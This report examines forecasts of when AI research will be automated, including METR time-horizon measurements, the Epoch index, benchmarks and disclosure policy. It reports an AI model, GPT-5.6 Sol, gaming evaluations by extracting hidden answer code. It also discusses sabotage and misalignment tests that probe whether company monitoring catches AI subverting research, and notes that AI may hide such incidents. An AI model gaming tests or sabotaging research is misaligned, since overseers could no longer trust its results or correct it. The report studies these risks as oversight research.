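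He also now thinks something dramatic is more likely to happen before then. In 2025 he put the chance of a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves its own software at enormous speed without many more chips, at about 10% over the following decade. In November 2026 he put it at 10–20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that either figure was high enough to require serious planning.

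Patel argued for a year and a half that AI models were less useful than they seemed because they couldn't learn the way people do. He now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position less. In 2025 they rejected scenarios of very sudden progress. They now take recursive self-improvement seriously enough that they have started a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani to measure how close it is. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace of change in society will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations can adapt.

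## The case that present evidence does not fix a date

The early and late forecasts rest partly on the same facts. The AI Futures Project sees Claude's growing share of Anthropic's coding as a step towards full automation, while Narayanan sees AI shrinking only one part of the job. Some researchers conclude that nobody can yet work out a date from the evidence. They think a careful forecaster should take both 2028 and 2045 seriously, rather than settle on a date in between, because the observations so far would be unsurprising in either case.

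The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, says that AI progress in general could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030.

### The CSET workshop

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed, day-and-a-half workshop on the automation of AI R&D. Researchers, forecasters and policy experts from AI companies, government, universities and civil society compared their expectations. The participants included Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and Sayash Kapoor, so both sides were represented.

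In January 2026, Toner and colleagues reported considerable agreement among participants. AI companies were already using their best models to build better ones, often before releasing them. One employee had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Most participants expected such use to grow. They broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but differed widely on how likely it was.

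They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- *Explosion:* AI takes over more and more of the work. Productivity rises by perhaps 20% at first, then tenfold, then a hundredfold, and faster research soon removes any remaining bottlenecks.
- *Fizzle:* AI takes over more and more of the work, but research yields too little for the gains to keep compounding, and capabilities level off.
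- *Amdahl's law:* AI takes over some activities, such as coding, but people still have to do others, such as devising new research programmes, and these set the pace.
- *Expanding pie:* Research may speed up a great deal, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

AI could take over most of the coding in any of these, so the growth in AI-written code does little to tell them apart.

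Each side can also explain away results that seem to count against it. In mid-2025, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict that the model would catch up once developers fixed it. When AI automates more tasks, people who expect fast progress think this will help to automate the rest. Those who expect slow progress reply that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and score, so AI is only reaching the next obstacle sooner.

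Events can still prove such explanations wrong. If developers improve the software and the model still can't use a mouse, the software no longer explains the failure. But someone who believes that AI will eventually hit a limit can keep believing it until AI has automated nearly everything.

### What is missing

Benchmarks quickly become too easy for new AI models. Sarma and colleagues cite MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the human expert level of about 90%, and many later models scored in the high 80s. Once scores level off near the top, a benchmark shows only the minimum that AI can do. Researchers can write a harder one, but its scores are on a new scale, and nobody knows what score would correspond to a capable researcher. Scores can also be too high because the questions have leaked into the training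 data. In one check on MMLU, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57% of the time.

Tests are also tidier than real work. Toner and colleagues call a task "messy" if, for example, its instructions are vague, it depends on a lot of context, or success is hard to measure. Test designers mostly avoid messy tasks because they are harder to specify and grade. In January, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for generating research ideas or setting strategy. Researchers have since begun to test these skills, but on small samples, such as Anthropic's 129 research detours and the two unpublished papers that Kapoor's team used.

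Companies mostly count output, such as merged code, but forecasters need to know about progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that a company might need more automation just to maintain its old pace. Tests of the resulting models measure progress more directly, but their results conflict. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. METR's November report on Anthropic supports the steeper trend, at least on well-specified tasks.

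Even if a laboratory's research clearly sped up, nobody could tell from the speedup alone whether AI had caused it, because nobody can observe the same laboratory without AI. An experimenter could take AI away from some engineers for a few weeks and compare them with colleagues who kept it. This would measure how much AI helps with their tasks, but both groups would still be using code and data that AI had helped to produce. No company is likely to give up AI for a year to see how much progress it would make without it.

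The company's compute and staff are also growing. Suppose its models improve at twice the old rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it has made progress 1.8 times as fast; if it accounts for 30%, 1.3 times. The published curve looks the same in both cases, so the estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress depends heavily on METR's guess that the share is 80%.

Finally, AI companies hold most of the relevant data and choose what to publish. Toner and colleagues say that companies often have little incentive to collect these data, may consider them commercially sensitive, and may release what helps them attract investors. Chan and colleagues add that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention.

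The published figures are also hard to compare, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) complain in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Anthropic says that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work, while OpenAI says that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Neither figure can be converted into the other. Such figures are also easy to over-interpret. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, take the 26% to mean that AI is increasingly making decisions about safety and deployment, but they also report that people still make the most consequential of these decisions.

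### Fourteen indicators

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures that would show more fully how far automation has gone, how fast AI is progressing and whether people can still oversee the research.

| Indicator | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on AI R&D tasks | Whether AI could do parts of the work | Questions may leak into training data, and real work is messier |
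| Trials comparing AI, people, and people using AI | Whether people still add anything | Results depend on the participants' skill and the choice of tasks |
| Tests in which an AI has orders to sabotage research | Whether the company's monitoring would catch it | An AI acting on its own might behave differently |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How closely people need to supervise the AI | The AI may recognize the test and behave better |
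| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | How fast AI development is becoming more efficient | Better data or larger training runs may be the cause |
| Staff surveys | Where researchers find AI useful | People misjudge how much time AI saves them |
| AI's role in major decisions | Whether AI helps to set the direction of research | Staff may play down its role, and the decisions may be poor |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they are moving from doing the work to directing and checking AI | Company priorities may have changed |
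| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Whether review is keeping up | Defects in research may take years to appear |
| Incidents in which AI subverts research | How much supervision AI needs in practice | AI may hide them, and misunderstandings can look like sabotage |
| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Whether companies need fewer people | Funding and the job market also affect hiring |
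| How the company divides its compute | Whether more of it goes to internal AI agents | Customer demand also affects the division |
| Compute's share of R&D spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Larger training runs and dearer chips also raise it |
| What AI may do without human approval | How much autonomy the company allows | Staff may grant exceptions or approve without really checking |

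The staff surveys need particular caution. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

Chan and colleagues think the indicators are most useful together. If compute's share of a company's spending rises, the company may only be training larger models. Automation is a more likely explanation if more compute also goes to internal agents and researchers spend more of their time checking AI's work.

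Most of the indicators show automation only after it has happened, and they may barely change when automation speeds up progress the most. Suppose AI does 98% of the work, and the pace of progress is limited by the remaining 2%, in which people choose research directions. If AI then takes over that choice, its share rises by only two percentage points, but progress could accelerate dramatically. The number of researchers could be just as uninformative, since companies may keep hiring people as long as they need human direction.

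Another indicator Toner and colleagues suggest is whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do. This would help to distinguish the four pictures from the workshop, because the expanding pie becomes more plausible if such work keeps appearing. Toner and colleagues also propose tracking the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it has released.

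### Faults in the forecasts

Sarma and colleagues found further problems when they reviewed methods for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. AGI is a broader target than automating AI R&D, but forecasters use many of the same methods for both.

The most basic problem is that AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can check who predicts it well. People who do well on short-term questions may do badly on this one. There is no evidence on whether the judgement of AI researchers, who know the technology, or of experienced forecasters should count for more. Forecasts of nearer milestones are easier to check, and Todd has scored recent predictions.

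There are also few forecasting models, and small teams built most of them. Outsiders haven't systematically tried to reproduce their results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. Some models estimate when AI will match the human brain's computing power, but estimates of that power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in the assumptions can move the date by decades.

Forecasters also rely on benchmarks that may not be independent of AI companies. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced the score of its o3 model.

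Forecasts can influence the outcome. Forecasts of early dates attract money and talent, which may speed up development, or they may prompt regulation that slows it down. Moore's law began as an observation about the pace of progress, but the chip industry used it as a shared target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

Sarma and colleagues conclude that specific dates are a weak signal, but they rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust one because it appears across several methods. That rating seems generous, because they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so different methods could all be wrong in the same direction.

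### Waiting for better evidence

Governments have to decide what to do even if forecasters leave the date open. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Sarma and colleagues don't think waiting for consensus is viable, since experts may keep disagreeing until events settle the question.

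Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little data on the hardest tasks in AI research, such as setting strategy, until shortly before the research is fully automated. By then a government might have little time to hire experts or write rules.

This is a good reason to prepare for early automation, but it doesn't make early automation more likely. The same reasoning could justify almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues list some drawbacks of acting too soon: rules that favour large companies over startups, barriers to open-source development, and research that nobody starts. They prefer measures that would be useful on any timeline, such as giving governments the expertise to evaluate AI systems.

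They also recommend choosing in advance which signs would prompt a rethink, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Even this sign is hard to apply, because whether Anthropic has passed the halfway mark depends on what counts as "substantially". AI does at least large chunks of the work under close human direction in more than 90% of Anthropic's AI R&D, but it leads only 26%.

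In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of "pacing" automated AI development. IFP examined their claim that the companies were close to fully automating AI R&D and found it uncertain but supported by some evidence. It recommended 23 preparatory measures, which it chose partly because they would cost little or bring other benefits if the risks turned out to be small.

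### What companies disclose

Most public information about AI R&D automation comes from companies that choose to share it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The pilot was designed to assess the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, not to measure how much the agents speed up research. METR says the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identifies. The redactions in its later study of Anthropic were much more damaging.

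The law requires some disclosure too. Under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers have to plan for risks from models they use internally and report on their safeguards. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. But these rules are about managing risk, and Toner and colleagues found that they revealed little about how far automation had gone.

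Several groups want governments to collect that information. Pistillo and colleagues propose that a US federal task force write a minimum standard so that companies report comparable measures. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a policy blueprint from an advocacy group, would require developers to disclose the automation of their own R&D confidentially to the federal government. Chan and colleagues also favour confidential reporting for sensitive measures, perhaps giving the government only industry-wide totals. Companies might share more if their reports were confidential, but independent forecasters would learn little unless the government published some of the results.

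Compulsory disclosure could also backfire. Some workshop participants with government experience said companies were already willing to share information informally with agencies. Toner and colleagues warn that a strict legal duty to disclose could give company lawyers more say over what staff share and lock in a list of indicators that soon goes out of date.

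## Do capability trends predict a date?

Forecasters who name a date often take a measure of AI capability that has risen steadily, decide what level would be enough to automate research, and work out when the trend will reach that level. One such measure is METR's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks AI can do, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Another is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale. Both trends are steady enough to extend, but it is hard to say what level on either measure would be enough.

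### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, uses 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds, and the longest take more than a working day. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score.

METR then measures how long the tasks take people. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. This gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The professionals start each task without background, like a new contractor, and someone who already knew the project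 would probably finish sooner, according to METR's guide to its results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Next, the AI model attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on time and text. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores. METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which can be written as

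P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the probability that the model succeeds, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 1/(1 + 1), or one half.

The same curve gives the horizon at any other reliability. Setting P to 0.8 makes (t/h)^b equal to 0.25, so the 80% horizon is h × 0.25^(1/b). METR's first estimates for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as quoted in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two figures imply that b is about 0.8. With the same b, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about two hours and a 99% horizon of just over two minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

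A 12-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours, though it usually finishes them several times faster. That success rate is an average, and results vary widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Doing short tasks in bulk doesn't lengthen an AI's horizon, because METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

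### How fast the horizon is growing

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon was roughly a fifth as long but grew at a similar rate.

Growth has since been faster. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Using the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Doubling "about every four months" fairly describes the recent trend, but the figure depends on the start date used.

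The doubling time also depends on the tasks. Since 2023, it has been 165 days on METR's previous task set and 131 days on the new one. The new set lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but it didn't choose them by a fixed rule, and another reasonable selection could have given a different slope.

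METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

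### How far to trust the numbers

The trend is more reliable than any one point on it. METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The newsletter Understanding AI quotes her colleague David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

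The interval is so wide because METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't to bracket its ability, and METR was running out of tasks that were too hard. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. The November update extends the range, but Faisal says most of its human times are estimates too.

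OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how badly the method can fail near its ceiling. In June, METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting such runs as failures, as METR usually does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks had no runs left.

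METR rejected all three figures. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also called Mythos 5 "roughly on-trend", although it could not bound the model's time horizon. These judgements were sensible for a safety review, but they don't make either model fresh evidence that the trend has continued.

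Errors in the human times affect the length of METR's time horizons much more than their doubling time. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, so a task that most people failed could look short because a few experts finished it quickly. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that makes every horizon twice as long doesn't change the slope. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the slope, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

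A tenfold increase in the time horizon may also reflect a larger or smaller gain in ability depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. In this analysis, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

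This could explain some of the fast growth since 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of less than four minutes, but not the growth after early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes in November, a doubling every 3.7 months. This rate is based on only two models, both with wide intervals, but both were beyond the easy stretch.

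### From a horizon to a date

A forecaster can estimate how long the horizon will take to grow from h to a longer task length T by multiplying the number of doublings, log2(T/h), by the doubling time. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year is about 2,000. From a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, a one-month task is 3.8 doublings away and a one-year task is 7.4. If the 80% horizon stays five times shorter than the 50% horizon, requiring 80% reliability adds 2.3 doublings.

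| Target | Doublings from 12 hours | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month task, 50% success | 3.8 | May 2027 | May 2028 |
| One-month task, 80% success | 6.1 | Early 2028 | September 2029 |
| One-year task, 50% success | 7.4 | July 2028 | June 2030 |
| One-year task, 80% success | 9.7 | May 2029 | October 2031 |

All these dates come from the same starting point, yet the earliest and latest are more than four years apart. The choice of target matters about as much as the growth rate. A forecaster who thinks AI must succeed at one-month tasks half the time will say 2027 or 2028, while one who requires 80% success on one-year tasks will say 2029 or 2031. With METR's 89-day doubling time, 50% success would come even earlier, in January 2027 for one-month tasks and around the end of 2027 for one-year tasks.

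The starting point is uncertain too. With a four-month doubling time, one-month tasks arrive between July 2026 and October 2027, depending on which end of Opus 4.6's interval is used. METR's November figure of about a week suggests that July 2026 is too early, although the tasks have changed. Starting from 40 hours in November and doubling every 3.6 months gives mid-2027 for one-month tasks and mid-2028 for one-year tasks, nearly the same as the faster column of the table.

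In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she set her own median forecast at 24 hours and gave a one-in-five chance that the horizon would exceed 40. By November it was about 40 hours, so growth over this period was much faster than the long-run trend implied. The measured horizon falls between the table's November figures of 29 hours for seven-month doubling and 57 hours for four-month doubling. The model measured, GPT-6 Astra, had been released before November, which slightly favours the faster rate.

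A forecaster still has to judge which row of the table to use. The 2,000-hour row seems a natural choice for a project that takes a researcher a year, but most researchers divide such a project into smaller pieces and check the results as they go. AI that could do pieces that take a person a week might then be enough, if someone, or another AI, could divide the work well. However, METR's agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole.

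Other kinds of work may also follow the same trend but lag far behind coding. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and operating a computer by screen and mouse. It found similar exponential growth from very different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon for some essential part of research is ten times shorter than its horizon for coding, that part will take 3.3 more doublings than coding to reach the same horizon, or 13 more months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one.

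### Why the same data fit different curves

The dates in the table assume exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. METR compared an exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, and found that the exponential fitted the results for models from 2019 to March 2025 much better. The trend could still bend later, because several different curves look exponential early on.

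An S-shaped, or logistic, curve starts out exponential and then levels off. If the horizon would reach E without a ceiling, a ceiling of L limits it to E/(1 + E/L). Suppose L is 120 hours. When the horizon is 12 hours, the S-curve is only 10% below the exponential, a difference too small to detect when the measured horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. Even when the S-curve reaches 40 hours, the exponential is only at 60. Yet under that ceiling, AI would never reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks.

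METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing. When the trend shows no slowdown, tiny changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it doesn't make a ceiling unlikely.

Growth could also slow without stopping. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, but predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of the compute that companies spend. While that fraction is small, a company can multiply it quickly by moving compute from other uses. After that, the compute spent on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months in November suggests that this slowdown hadn't started yet.

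Other forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last. Suppose that the first takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. AI would then reach one-month tasks in March 2027, two months sooner than with steady doubling, and one-year tasks in December 2027 instead of July 2028. By mid-2029 the formula gives an infinite horizon, meaning that the length of a task would no longer affect whether AI could do it. This is conceivable, since someone who can manage a four-year project may need few new skills to manage an eight-year one.

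AI could also shorten the doubling time by speeding up its own development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A one-time speedup would only make the trend line steeper.

So far the evidence for an upward curve is mixed. Doubling times have fallen since 2019, as such a curve would predict. But a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR had already measured for models since 2024, though on different tasks. One early forecast of this kind was also too high. The faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, as a commenter in tdo's thread noted. Opus 4.5's was about one hour if the usual fivefold ratio held.

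### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks rather than a single collection of tasks, and it doesn't depend on human timings. Epoch AI fits a statistical model to the results, giving each AI system an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score. Two systems can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough other systems' results link those tests. The index can therefore keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate if harder ones replace them.

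Epoch AI estimated in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes a little over four months. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November described the result as above the earlier trend, and within days OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it.

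A straight line on the index is consistent with exponential growth in the time horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months while the index gains 14 points a year, each doubling adds about 4.7 points to the index. By this rough conversion, Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra equals about one doubling, the difference between a one-week task and a two-week task.

Two high scores in one month aren't enough to show that the index has started rising faster. They could also be a single jump, after which the index goes on rising at its old rate of 14 points a year. Over five years, growth at double the old rate would add 140 points, while a five-point jump followed by growth at the old rate would add 75.

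The same ambiguity affects the near-doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts with an internal version of the index. In a forum thread, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that the points fit about as well with a jump when the large Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. In another thread, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a similar explanation for a recent jump in how well OpenAI's models predict text. The company had struggled for two years to scale up the first stage of training, and when it solved the problem it may have collected two years of gains at once, which can't be repeated every year.

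Points on the index, like other benchmark scores, have no equivalent in human work. Lifland and colleagues try to relate the two by estimating how much each extra point speeds up software research, then extend that relationship to a superhuman AI researcher. They get December 2027 if they trust what Anthropic's staff report about their own productivity, and July 2027 if they assume that AI wasn't helping noticeably a year ago and the whole speedup has come since then. Both calculations use the same index, so the five-month difference comes entirely from how they convert points into speedup.

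High scores also don't guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure this gap by converting index scores into time horizons and comparing them with the length of task that AI completes in actual work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as the tasks completed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If those ratios stayed the same, a forecast date would move back by about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate and three years at the slower one.

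But Naam thinks the gap is widening, and if so, adding a fixed delay wouldn't correct the forecast. The comparison has weaknesses, which Naam discusses. For example, some of the tasks employees give to AI may be impossible, and Anthropic, which has published less detailed data, may be well ahead of the other two. The gap is still a more serious problem for the trend lines than the noise in METR's measurements, because better measurements of the same kind of task wouldn't remove it.

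### A test in 2027

The two growth rates in the table predict different results on long tasks by mid-2027. Four-month doubling gives a horizon of 167 hours in May 2027, and seven-month doubling gives about 54. With b at 0.8, METR's formula predicts that the best models will succeed at one-month tasks 50% of the time under four-month doubling and 29% under seven-month doubling. The standard error on a set of thirty such tasks would be about nine percentage points, so thirty tasks would be barely enough to distinguish the two growth rates.

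This test would be expensive. If three people did each of the thirty tasks, timing them would take seven and a half years of skilled work, which helps explain why METR estimates most of its times for long tasks. The tasks would also have to be new and private, and somebody would have to decide how to score cheating before seeing the results.

Trends on checkable tasks could at most predict when AI will automate checkable work. Predicting a date for research more broadly would also require testing AI on research projects whose quality experts have to judge. METR's November update includes a few tasks of this kind, such as designing a new AI evaluation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar"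 and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. The ratings improved, but there are too few of them to calculate a doubling time.

To settle whether capability trends predict a date for automated research, forecasters would need to measure how quickly several generations of models improve on month-long research projects judged by experts. If that rate matched the rate on checkable tasks, they could treat the performance gap between the two kinds of work as a fixed number of doublings and add the time those doublings take to their dates. If it were much slower, the dates in the table would apply only to software engineering, and the automation of research would need a separate forecast.

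## Can AI carry out a whole research project?

So far, experts have judged only a handful of whole research projects done by AI. In most tests, the AI does a smaller job for which people have already chosen the question, the measure of success and sometimes the method. AI now does extremely well at many of these jobs. It does worse when it has to make more of the choices itself, though the size of the drop differs between two of the most informative tests.

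### Repeating and engineering research

Research tasks are easiest to score when somebody has already completed them. In CORE-Bench, the agent starts with the original study's code and data, so it mostly has to get unfamiliar software running and find the right numbers in the output. The best systems now score close to the maximum on this benchmark.

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, gives the agent only the paper, so the agent has to write the code itself. A grader then checks the work against thousands of small requirements across 20 machine-learning papers. The best agent at the time scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours, while an OpenAI model scored 27%.

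MLE-Bench consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. It compares an AI agent's entries with the human leaderboard. In late 2024, the best agent did well enough to win a medal in 17% of the competitions. Companies have long since replaced the models behind these scores, so the scores are now useful mainly as a starting point.

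METR's RE-Bench, also from 2024, shows that a comparison between AI agents and people can depend heavily on the time allowed. It has seven problems in research engineering, such as making code run faster without changing its output. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Agents could try many standard improvements quickly, but people made better use of extra time. People would probably now need well over eight hours to overtake agents, because the agents' time horizon has since grown from less than an hour to about a week.

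PostTrainBench gives agents more freedom by letting them choose the data and training method they use to improve a small model. The best agents score only about half as high as AI companies' own teams, but the agents work under a fixed time limit and the teams did not. As with RE-Bench, the comparison depends on how much time each side gets.

A program scores the results in all these tests except PaperBench, where a language model grades them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out that automatic scoring is objective and easy to repeat, but works only for tasks where someone can define success in advance.

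### Reaching a fixed goal

The test in which Claude made training code 52 times as fast is a small version of the loop researchers go through when they run experiments. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic requires the final version to pass the same correctness checks as the original.

Speedups multiply, so a 52-fold gain amounts to nearly three fourfold gains in a row. A skilled person needs four to eight hours for the first fourfold gain. At that pace, the full 52-fold gain would take 11 to 23 hours, and probably longer, because the easy improvements come first. The AI's result is impressive, but it doesn't mean that AI could make a company's real training runs 52 times as fast, because the gain depends on how slow the code was to begin with, and AI companies have spent years making theirs efficient.

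Other systems have succeeded with the same kind of loop. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator scores the new versions. Agents have also beaten a human baseline in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In each case, people chose the goal, and the agent could test an idea by running it.

### An open problem with a score

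In April 2026 Anthropic tried the same approach on an unsolved problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one that makes mistakes. They chose this problem because people may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score was the share of the performance gap that a training method recovered:

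(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score that the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings on a forum. People had given each agent a vague starting direction, which helped a lot. In a run without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, but they still recovered almost three times as much as the two researchers.

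The comparison with people is rough. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, while the agents spent 800. The agents also started with the researchers' methods already written and could submit an unlimited number of answers for scoring. For an AI company, though, an agent's hour is so much cheaper than a person's that being able to use seven times as many hours is a real advantage.

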